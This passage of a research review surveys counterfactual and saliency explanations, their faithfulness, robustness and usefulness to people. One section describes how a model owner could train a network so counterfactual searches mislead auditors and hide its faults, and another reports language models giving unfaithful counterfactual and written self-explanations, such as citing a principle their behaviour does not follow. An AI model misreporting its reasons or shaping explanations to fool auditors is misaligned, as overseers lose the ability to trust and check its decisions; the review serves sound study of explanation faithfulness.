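The evidence for adversarial training is somewhat better. *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), a Delft bachelor's thesis like Pezzali's, used two versions of the ECCCo search, both without its conformal term. One stopped as soon as the target class had a probability above 0.5. The other continued until the gradient had almost vanished or 1,000 steps had passed, which usually took the input deep into the target class. The last two columns give the implausibility of the resulting counterfactuals.

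| Data | Training | Accuracy, % | Just past the boundary | Deep in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 98.1 | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| | Weak attacks | 98.3 | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| | Strong attacks | 96.9 | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing | Ordinary | 85.7 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| | Weak attacks | 84.0 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| | Strong attacks | 77.1 | 1.20 | 2.76 |

For digits, adversarial training improved both kinds of counterfactual, and the deep ones improved most. For housing, it improved the counterfactuals near the boundary but moved the network's representation of a typical class member further from real data. A short counterfactual can therefore become more realistic while the network's representation of the class gets worse. Senthilkumar measured only plausibility and relied on the energy term for faithfulness, so the thesis doesn't show that adversarial training makes counterfactuals more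 faithful.

The group behind ECCCo went on to use counterfactuals during training. In *Counterfactual Training*, the program repeatedly searches for counterfactuals $x'$ of some training examples and pairs each with a real example $x^+$ of the target class. Apart from a term that keeps the energies from growing too large, the network minimises

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{div}} \big[ \mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+ \mid y^+) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+) \big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, L\big(f(\tilde{x}), y\big).$$

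The middle term lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual, and the two effects balance out as counterfactuals come to resemble real data. In the last term, $\tilde{x}$ is a counterfactual taken partway through the search, before any feature has changed by more than a set limit. The network must still give it the original label $y$, so the search also supplies adversarial examples with almost no extra computation.

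With ECCCo as the search method, implausibility fell by 16 percent on average across nine datasets. The reduction was 59 percent on one artificial dataset, about 10 percent on three credit and housing datasets, and practically zero on census data. The networks also became much more resistant to attack, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

However, the search found fewer counterfactuals. The share of attempts that changed the decision fell from 99 to 68 percent on the census data and from 100 to 72 percent on credit card data. The implausibility averages cover only successful attempts, so part of the improvement may come from difficult cases dropping out. The paper argues that longer searches would succeed more often, but when a search fails, the applicant gets no explanation.

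### When circumstances change

A person can follow a counterfactual that is faithful to the model and still not get the decision they wanted. The refused loan applicant needs an income of £45,000, which brings the score to exactly 0. Suppose the applicant's pay rise is £2,000 smaller than planned and their debt grows by £3,000. The score is then −1.3 and the bank refuses again. To be approved despite both setbacks, the applicant would have had to aim for an income of £51,500.

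Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, study such setbacks for explanations that minimise

$$\lVert z - x \rVert_1 + \lambda \lVert z - x \rVert_0,$$

the size of the change plus a penalty for each changed feature. For every feature, they specify the largest fall and the largest rise that could reasonably happen. Together, these limits form a box around the counterfactual $z$. In a linear model, checking the worst corner of the box is enough. In a neural network, the decision at one point of the box guarantees nothing about the others, so a program can generally only sample points and hope they are representative. An explanation counts as robust if, after a setback, the person can still reach the goal with little extra effort.

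In experiments on five datasets, Virgolin and Fracaros found that counterfactuals were often not robust. Setbacks could make the necessary change much larger than expected, or even impossible, although they were drawn at random and not chosen to be the worst. Including robustness in the search greatly reduced the extra change needed to recover from a setback. Robustness was easier to achieve for the features that an explanation changes than for those it leaves alone.

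That difference matters for sparse explanations because they leave most features unchanged. In the loan example, debt caused 0.9 of the 1.3-point shortfall, but the advice to earn £15,000 more doesn't mention it. Adding "provided your debt doesn't grow" would make the explanation longer but warn the applicant that more debt could still lead to rejection.

### A network trained to mislead

A model's owner could also use training to shape counterfactuals dishonestly. *Counterfactual Training* lets developers protect a feature such as age, so that the network relies on it less. The paper warns that an owner could misuse this to base explanations on features that some groups find harder to change.

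*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) demonstrates a more direct attack, which exploits the fact that a small change in the input can lead the search to a different counterfactual. For the one-feature network that approves inputs below −2 or above 5, for example, a gradient search from −0.9 moves right and stops at 5, a change of 5.9. From −1.1, it moves left and stops at −2, a change of 0.9. Shifting the input by 0.2 makes the suggested change more than six times smaller.

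A dishonest bank could train such bends into a network on purpose. An auditor who ran the search on the original records would find that every applicant needed a large change to be approved. The bank could then slightly alter the records of applicants it favoured, so that a much smaller change would get them approved.

The 2021 experiments manipulated four methods: Wachter and colleagues' method, a sparse version of it, one guided by typical examples of each class, and DiCE, which produces several different counterfactuals. Neither sparsity nor variety reliably prevented the manipulation. However, the experiments assumed that the model's designer knew which method the auditor would use, and they covered only neural networks. A companion paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), warns that bad actors can use similar tricks on both feature attributions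 and counterfactuals to hide a model's undesirable properties.

In the one-feature example, the deception depends on the search, not on the network's decisions. For both starting points, the nearest approved input is −2, at distances of 1.1 and 0.9. An auditor who computed the provably smallest change would therefore see almost no difference between the two distances, but proving that a change is the smallest is feasible only for small networks.

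### Many equally short explanations

A decision may have several equally short explanations, even when the bank is honest and the search is exact. The loan applicant has three options that each change one feature, and Ignatiev and colleagues counted a median of 19 shortest changes per decision in tree ensembles.

Showing only one counterfactual hides the role of the other features. It also hides that the selection depended on somebody's choice or on a random starting point. A bank could always pick the explanation least likely to prompt a complaint, and each one would still be valid and as short as possible. The alternatives can also differ in how well they still work after a setback, and a person who sees only one can't compare them.

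The usual reply, which goes back to Wachter and colleagues, is to show several different counterfactuals. Virgolin and Fracaros note that a set can give people more than one way to act and reveal more about the decision boundary near them. But a set loses much of the brevity that makes a single counterfactual attractive. Nineteen explanations with two changes each would contain 38 changes, more than the number of features in many credit datasets. Requiring variety can also make the later explanations worse. For example, after the loan applicant has been shown more income and less debt, the only single-feature change left is living at the same address for thirty more years.

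Generating several counterfactuals also doesn't make any one of them more faithful. If the search tends to find accidental quirks of the network, a varied set may just reflect several of these quirks.

For a linear model, a single sentence can replace the whole set of counterfactuals: the applicant is £15,000 of income short, and £1,000 less debt counts as much as £1,500 more income. A neural network doesn't weigh features against each other at a fixed rate, so a sentence like this would hold only near one input. A simpler compromise is to give one counterfactual in full and name the other features that could have changed the decision on their own. The loan applicant's explanation would then add, "Less debt or a longer time at your address could also have changed the decision."

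## Do minimal edits explain the decisions of language models?

A counterfactual can raise a loan applicant's income by one pound or brighten a pixel in a photograph very slightly. Text can't be changed this gradually, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "dull" to "gripping". A network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a step along that gradient almost always ends at a list that matches no word. Deleting a word avoids this problem but can leave an unnatural sentence.

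There are also too many possible edits to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 230-word film review has about 11.5 million one-word replacements and 66 trillion two-word ones. Some early methods therefore only picked out words already in the text.

### Selecting a few words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A generator reads the text and selects some of its words, which form the rationale. An encoder then makes the prediction from the rationale alone. If $z_t$ is 1 for a selected word and 0 for any other, training minimises the average of

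$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

where $x$ is the text and $y$ the correct rating. The first sum counts the selected words, so it is an L0 penalty. The second counts switches between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases. Five adjacent words in the middle of a review cause two switches, while five scattered words cause ten.

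Because a word is either in or out, the prediction error has no gradient with respect to the selection. Lei and colleagues estimated one from random samples. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the on/off choice with a random number between 0 and 1. They stretch its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cut off both ends, so the result is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The expected number of selected words,

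$$\mathbb{E}[L_0] = \sum_i \big(1 - P(z_i = 0)\big),$$

does have a gradient. Users can also set the share of words they want, and training adjusts the penalty to reach it.

Both groups used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. Each method selected 13 or 14 percent of the words for appearance and 7 percent for smell and for palate. The attention baseline selects the words a network gives the most weight.

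| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention baseline | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

The encoder can't read the unselected words, which is a stronger guarantee than a saliency map offers. But the generator reads the whole review, and its choice of words could reveal the rating, as the choice of pixels could in Carter and colleagues' experiments. For example, it might select a comma for good beers and a full stop for bad ones. The high precision suggests that this rarely happened here.

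Rationales of this kind also can't explain a classifier already in use, because the method trains a new one. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) instead leaves the existing model unchanged and looks for the fewest inputs that preserve its performance.

### Deleting words until one is left

Input reduction, from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, also works on an existing model. It defines the importance of word $i$ as the fall in the model's confidence in its answer $y$ when that word is missing:

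$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

The program estimates each word's importance from the gradient, deletes the least important word, and repeats as long as the answer stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter.

The shortened questions often made no sense. One model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the program cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, 2.3 words remained, both for questions about a paragraph and for questions about an image. With the shortened questions, people's accuracy fell from 81 to 32 percent on the paragraph questions and from 76 to 41 percent on the image questions. On the paragraph questions, people hardly preferred the remaining words to the same number of words chosen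 at random.

The deleted words are more informative than the ones that remain. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos". The paragraph describes two teams, so nobody could answer the question without the name, yet the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9, so its answer evidently didn't depend on the name. This doesn't show that "did" was the reason for the answer about Tesla. The model still had the whole paragraph, so it may just have selected the phrase that looked most like an answer. Running it with an empty question would test this.

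Some of the surviving words do reflect a pattern in the data. In a third task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the reduced sentences to a network with a different design, it made the same prediction as the original network for 81 percent of them. The second sentences in this dataset contain wording that predicts the label, and both networks could have learned it.

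Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a network to give uncertain outputs on fragments. They trained the models further to do so. Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed, but the paragraph questions now kept five words on average after reduction, and the one about Tesla became "spend Astor money on ?". As with adversarial training, the more readable explanation describes the retrained network, not the original.

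### Rewriting the text

MiCE, short for Minimal Contrastive Editing, replaces words instead of deleting them. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, first train an editor, a language model that fills gaps in a text to suit a given label. The search then works as follows:

1. Rank the words by the L1 norm of the classifier's gradient with respect to their embeddings, and blank out the top share.
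2. Give the editor the remaining text and the wanted label, and sample 15 ways of filling the gaps.
3. Use binary search to find a small share of blanked words that is still enough to change the label.
4. If nothing works, continue from the three most promising versions, for at most three rounds.

| Task | Labels changed, % | Words changed, % | Words changed with random blanks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
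| Film reviews | 100 | 17.3 | 25.7 |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2 | 26.1 | 37.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 91.5 | 33.1 | 44.0 |

The gradient therefore helped keep the edits short, although they still changed between a sixth and a third of the words. The edited texts were about as predictable to a second language model as the originals, which suggests they read naturally.

An edit by MiCE exposed a classifier's reliance on numerical ratings as a shortcut. Replacing "7/10" with "4/10" at the end of a glowing film review changed the classifier's output to "negative". In 902 edits that each changed at most 5 percent of a review, Ross and colleagues found that numerical ratings were among the words MiCE removed or inserted most often relative to how common they were. The editor may have contributed to this pattern, because it had also learned which ratings go with which label. But the classifier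 did change its output when the rating changed, and swapping ratings by hand in other reviews would show how often this happens.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may contain unnecessary changes. The search also takes about 15 seconds per review.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A large language model can skip the search, because a user can simply ask it. Suppose it has rated a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as likely to develop heart disease. Asked what would have changed its answer, it might reply that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. Anyone with access to the model can check this in three steps:

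1. Ask the model for its decision.
2. Ask it to edit the input so that its decision would change.
3. Start a new conversation, show it only the edited input, and ask the original question again.

Testing the edit in a new conversation changes the result, as Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* They tested seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on six datasets. In one task, each model had to revise an arithmetic problem so that its own answer would rise by 1 to 10. In a new conversation, the revised problem led to the intended answer in 0 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the model could still see the earlier conversation, the range was 17 to 86 percent, and one model rose from 0 to 86 percent. The earlier conversation contained the requested answer, so the models probably repeated it.

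One problem describes a box that starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Its weight triples, grows by 2 pounds and then doubles, which gives 16. Asked to make the answer 25, a model changed the first amount to 3 pounds, which gives 22, when 3.5 pounds would have given 25. It then solved the edited problem incorrectly and answered 26.

The models did much better at reversing the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Six of the seven succeeded at least 84 percent of the time, but their successful edits changed 42 to 76 percent of the text on average. Replacing most of a sentence reveals little about which words determined the original answer.

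### Large edits that work and small edits that fail

It is hard to measure how much of an edit to free text was necessary, because nobody can check every shorter edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using three tasks with fewer than 2,000 possible cases each. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease, based on two to four features. The researchers described every case in words and recorded each model's answer, so they knew the smallest change that would alter any decision.

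They measured distance by dividing each feature's change by its range and averaging over the features. The excess distance is how much further an edit goes than the smallest one that works. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, first when asked only for a counterfactual and then when asked for the smallest one:

| Task | Excess distance, any edit | Excess distance, smallest edit | Exact minimum found, any edit, % | Exact minimum found, smallest edit, % |
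|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3 | 26.2 |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0 | 23.9 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 17.5 |

When o3 could make any edit, all of its edits changed its decision. When it had to make the smallest edit, only about 40 percent did, and the excess distances are calculated only from those. The other six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, showed the same conflict between keeping an edit small and changing the decision. On the income task, the average share of edits that changed the decision fell from 97 to 36 percent. No model found the exact minimum more than 32 percent of the time on any task.

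Many of the large edits were trivial. To make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest one available in 46 percent of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Almost any model would call that house expensive, so the edit reveals nothing specific to o3. Other edits well past the decision boundary can be informative, such as the typical class members that ECCCo generates.

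Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Unstable decisions.** They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Of the edits that had failed, 91 percent failed under every wording.
- **Trouble with distances.** When o3 had to pick the nearest of four houses, it was right every time. Weaker models were right 58 to 72 percent of the time, so this may explain some of their failures.
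- **Poor self-prediction.** In 30 written reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if the decision belonged to some other system.

The third cause looks most likely, but telling the model to predict its own answers raised the share of successful edits only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

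### Larger and newer models

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models from two families. For film reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest, averaged over three ways of asking. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points on average. In a table by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model of a pair produced more valid edits in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that smaller models tended to do better.

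Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to first list the words behind their decision and then change only some of those words. The table shows how this affected the largest models on film reviews. The last column gives the share of edits that fell within passages people had marked as evidence.

| Model | Request | Answers changed, % | Text changed, % | Edits in marked evidence, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
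| Llama 70B | Direct | 82.4 | 11.7 | 43.9 |
| | Words first | 89.4 | 8.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen 32B | Direct | 92.0 | 25.8 | 42.5 |
| | Words first | 82.4 | 10.3 | 60.2 |
| Qwen 72B | Direct | 94.0 | 22.0 | 54.3 |
| | Words first | 82.9 | 11.3 | 59.8 |

Listing the words first made the edits shorter and more like what a person would choose. For the two Qwen models, it also made the edits less likely to work, so a reader could easily prefer the less reliable explanation. Across all models and both tasks, though, listing the words first raised the success rate about as often as it lowered it.

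Kalyvas and colleagues call the success rate "faithfulness", but it measures only validity. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would flip the decision of almost any competent classifier of film reviews. A larger model may therefore succeed because it is better at classifying reviews, not because it is better at predicting its own decisions. Testing each edit on a second model would help to distinguish these explanations, since an edit that relies on self-prediction should work better on the model that wrote it.

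Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made a similar comparison with ordinary written explanations. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, decisions about health, business and ethics. Other models then predicted each model's answer on a similar case, with at most two features changed, first without and then with its explanation. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the two accuracies, the score is

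$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects. An improvement from 80 to 85 percent would score 25 percent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

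But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Other tests are less favourable. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated only weakly with their behaviour, at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it about as well, at 0.28. This is compatible with the more favourable result, because a model might be able to report what mattered in one decision without being able to predict its behaviour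 in general.

The 2025 boundary tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their percentages may be out of date. Newer models still vary in how well they can report having relied on a user's suggestion. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested twelve on this, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and the lowest scorer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did no better than guessing.

### What a pass or a failure shows

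If the model gives the edited input the same answer as the original, the explanation was false. A doctor who had read that the model would predict low risk at a blood pressure of 110 would be wrong about the model. A single failure could still be chance, because many models choose their words partly at random. Repeating the question and comparing how often each answer appears is safer.

A pass shows that the whole edit changes this model's answer to this input, but not that every part of the edit was necessary or that the model gave its real reason. Edits that shouldn't matter are the most informative. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a system in which one model investigates another's unexpected behaviour by editing its prompts. Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the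 function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The new names don't change what the function does, so the drop is strong evidence that the old names caused the misreading.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved even on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training, but training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can run the edited prompt doesn't need the prediction.

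A model can also test an edit if it has access to a fresh copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation, so it let them query such a copy instead. With the same access, a model could improve its counterfactuals by proposing an edit, testing it on the copy, and then undoing unnecessary changes. The resulting edit would pass the test even if the model couldn't explain why it worked.

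## Do sparse explanations help people inspect a model?

Researchers keep explanations short to help the people who read them, but they seldom test whether those people benefit. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of counterfactual research in which only about 7 percent of papers compared different methods in a user test. Some existing studies measure whether people like an explanation, others whether it helps them predict the model's outputs, and a few whether it helps them notice the model's faults. An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, a refused loan applicant may be happy with "earn £15,000 more" and still be unable to guess how the bank would treat a neighbour with less debt.

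### Do people like short explanations?

The computer scientists Mark Keane and Barry Smyth argued in 2020 that a good counterfactual should change only one or two features, because people find such comparisons easier to understand. Many designers of new methods have adopted this idea. Markou and colleagues minimise the number of changed features to make their counterfactuals more interpretable, and Bender and colleagues consider sparse edits part of making an image counterfactual understandable.

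Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested the assumption on 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for one and submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as their position and working hours. They then learned that the application had failed and saw five alternative profiles that would have succeeded, with the differences highlighted. Some profiles differed from the participant's own in one feature and others in ten or more. Participants rated each profile from 1 to 7 on how reasonable it was as an explanation and how willing they would be to act on it.

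Neither the number of changed features (p = 1.00) nor the L1 size of the change (p = 0.35) had a detectable effect on whether people found an explanation reasonable. Some people distrusted small changes. One participant asked, "That's it?" when the only difference was a university degree instead of a junior college one. Another gave the top rating to an explanation with ten changes, including a rise from employee to company president. But people were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off.

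The design also shows that such ratings reveal little about faithfulness. Every application failed because the loan was a third of the applicant's income and a hidden rule rejected any loan above a quarter of income. The explanations never mentioned income, so none gave the real reason, yet one participant called a list of ten changes "a solid reason".

People tend to prefer shorter explanations when they have to choose. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 online workers a series of refused loans, each with two possible ways to get approval. The workers chose the option with fewer changes about 69 percent of the time and the one with the smaller L1 distance about 64 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the figures show a moderate preference for sparsity, though Choudhury and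 colleagues take them as evidence that the standard measures capture preferences poorly.

Personal circumstances predicted choices better. In a second study, 41 people each made 25 such choices, from which a statistical model estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature. These estimates became the weights $w_i$ in a personal version of the L1 distance:

$$d_w(x, x') = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\mathrm{range}_i}.$$

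In the loan model, the refused applicant could earn £15,000 more or pay off a £10,000 debt. Both options change one feature, so they are equally sparse. If incomes range over £100,000 and debts over £50,000, dividing each change by its range gives distances of 0.15 and 0.20, which favours the higher income. If the applicant finds it twice as hard to raise their income, doubling the weight on income raises its distance to 0.30, and paying off the debt is better.

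In a later session, participants chose the option with the smaller personal distance over the one with the smaller ordinary distance 80.2 percent of the time. They also had limits, and one refused any plan that required a credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the numbers made no difference. The choices were hypothetical and involved only five features, so the results may not apply to real applicants with more complicated records.

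Collecting 25 choices from every applicant would be impractical for most banks. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) found that the same kind of statistical model performed best among the methods compared, but only when language models supplied additional judgements in place of people. Those judgements may reflect that moving house is usually harder than working an extra hour, but they can't account for an applicant who is about to move anyway.

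Other recent studies also rely on ratings. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses ratings that 206 people gave to 30 counterfactuals on eight scales, including satisfaction, trust and complexity. In *iFlip* (2026), participants rated edited news sentences for completeness, understandability and cohesiveness. Like the saliency map ratings from 65 students, these scores measure only people's impressions.

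### How people edit images

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals rather than rate them. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. The students saw the wrong and correct labels, then edited each digit with a digital pen and eraser to help the program label it correctly. The researchers told half the students to make the smallest possible changes. Delaney and colleagues averaged the edits for each digit and compared the result with counterfactuals from four algorithms.

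The students made much larger changes than three of the algorithms, including the method of Wachter and colleagues and the Contrastive Explanations Method. The differences between the groups were very large compared with the variation within them (F = 332 for L1 and 314 for L2, both p < 0.001). REVISE, which searches a generator's compressed code, made larger changes than the students by L1 and changes of about the same size by L2. Students who tried to make minimal changes made smaller ones, but they still changed more than the minimal-edit algorithms.

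The students' digits also looked more typical of the correct class. Delaney and colleagues measured this by running the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and averaging its confidence, which was 0.94 for the students' digits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms' digits. A pilot with five people used 30 simple drawings, including one of a helicopter that a network had labelled "mushroom". People added rotor blades, while the algorithms made barely visible changes to a few pixels. A rotor blade covers many pixels but is only one meaningful part, so an edit that changes many pixels can still be sparse to a person.

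Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the new class, but their experiment measured what people draw, not which explanations they prefer or learn from. People can't make imperceptible changes to a hundred pixels with a pen, and correcting a digit is a different task from explaining why a network misread it. Averaging many drawings may also make the result look more typical than any single drawing. But it can't exaggerate the size of the edits, because the distance from the original to the average drawing is at most the average distance from the original to each drawing.

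### Can people predict the model?

In prediction tests, people usually see some of the model's decisions with explanations, then predict its decisions on new cases without them. Warren, Byrne and Keane ran two experiments with more than 330 people, using a simulated drink-driving app. People who had seen counterfactuals predicted the app's outputs better than those who had seen causal explanations or none. Choudhury and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues both cite these experiments as evidence for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals that changed only categories were easier to understand than those that mixed categories and quantities, so ease of understanding depends on more than the number of changed features.

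Other experiments have been less encouraging. In a study by van der Waa and colleagues, neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's predictions about an app that gave insulin advice, and people followed its advice even when it was wrong. Delaney and colleagues describe work in which people took longer and made more errors on questions involving counterfactuals. However, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found that people learned an unfamiliar game better from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. This may be because the players did not yet know what a typical case looked like.

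Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the most informative prediction test of saliency maps in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks and analysed about 240 in each. One task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, another used leaves from two plant families, and the third used two species of fox that a network often confused. Participants studied five images with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice. In the husky and fox tasks, the network was wrong about half of the images, so recognising the animals was little help. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests.

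| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Colin and colleagues found that the maps helped most with the husky classifier (η² = 0.089) and somewhat with the leaves (η² = 0.042), where η² is the share of the variation that the type of map explains. For the foxes, no map helped significantly. They attribute this to maps showing where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know which property of the ears matters. A counterfactual image might show this, but the study didn't include any.

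Colin and colleagues also asked whether simpler maps are more useful, estimating complexity by how well each map compresses as a JPEG file. The simplest maps were the most useful in the husky task, but the leaf results were inconclusive. Smooth patches compress better than scattered dots, so the husky result is better evidence for using simple shapes than for using few pixels. They measured faithfulness by how much the network's score fell when they removed the highlighted pixels. More faithful maps were no more useful and, if anything, slightly less so.

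### Can people catch a wrong answer?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether explanations help people judge a network's individual answers. They showed 320 people photographs with the network's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a saliency map or the three most similar training images with the same label. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third wrong ones, and a third were adversarial examples. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

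| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Also Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Also extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Also a map of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Also three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the training images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. They let people compare the photograph with real examples of the predicted class, while a Grad-CAM map often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. Maps from a program that finds prominent objects without using the network helped about as much as Grad-CAM.

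Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's extremal perturbation is the most relevant method here because it highlights only a small part of the image. Nguyen and colleagues combined regions covering 2.5 to 20 percent of each photograph. These maps significantly reduced participants' accuracy on dog breeds, as did the training images. On the attacked dog photographs, explanations tended to make people accept the network's wrong label. Few participants knew the breeds well, and a highlighted body part may have looked like evidence even when they couldn't judge it.

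The results were better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, people with maps reached up to 88.8 percent, against 84.8 percent for people with only confidence scores and 80.8 percent for a program that accepted labels above a confidence threshold. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the program, while people with training images did slightly better than it (82.9 against 81.1 percent). Maps can therefore help people check everyday objects, but they do little to make up for not knowing the subject.

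Automatic scores hardly predicted how useful the maps were to people. Nguyen and colleagues scored each map by how well it matched a box that people had drawn around the object, which measures whether the map looks sensible. The correlation between these scores and users' accuracy was at most 0.22, and close to zero in most cases. Colin and colleagues tested a score meant to measure faithfulness, and it did not predict usefulness well either.

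### Can people find a shortcut they don't suspect?

An auditor may need to find a fault that nobody has thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on one of three planted shortcuts: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it predict the class linked to that shortcut more than 85 percent of the time.

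They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Each group saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, TCAV scores, or only the predictions. TCAV scores measure how much an output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts.

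Only TCAV helped people detect the fault, and only when they had the warning and the shortcut was visible. A map can't highlight a tag that is missing from the image, so someone who inspects ordinary images may see nothing unusual. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps could suggest a shortcut where the network had none.

Their results seem to conflict with the husky task, where maps helped people work out a rule based on the background. This is probably because snow or grass fills much of a photograph and appears in many of them, while a rare tag or a slight blur is much harder to notice. Participants in the husky task also saw the network make mistakes that the background could explain.

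*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, but it relies on an automatic comparison of two networks' explanations, which might detect differences that a person would miss. Bender and colleagues' repair gain is also automatic, so a high gain doesn't show that a person looking at the pictures would have found the shortcut.

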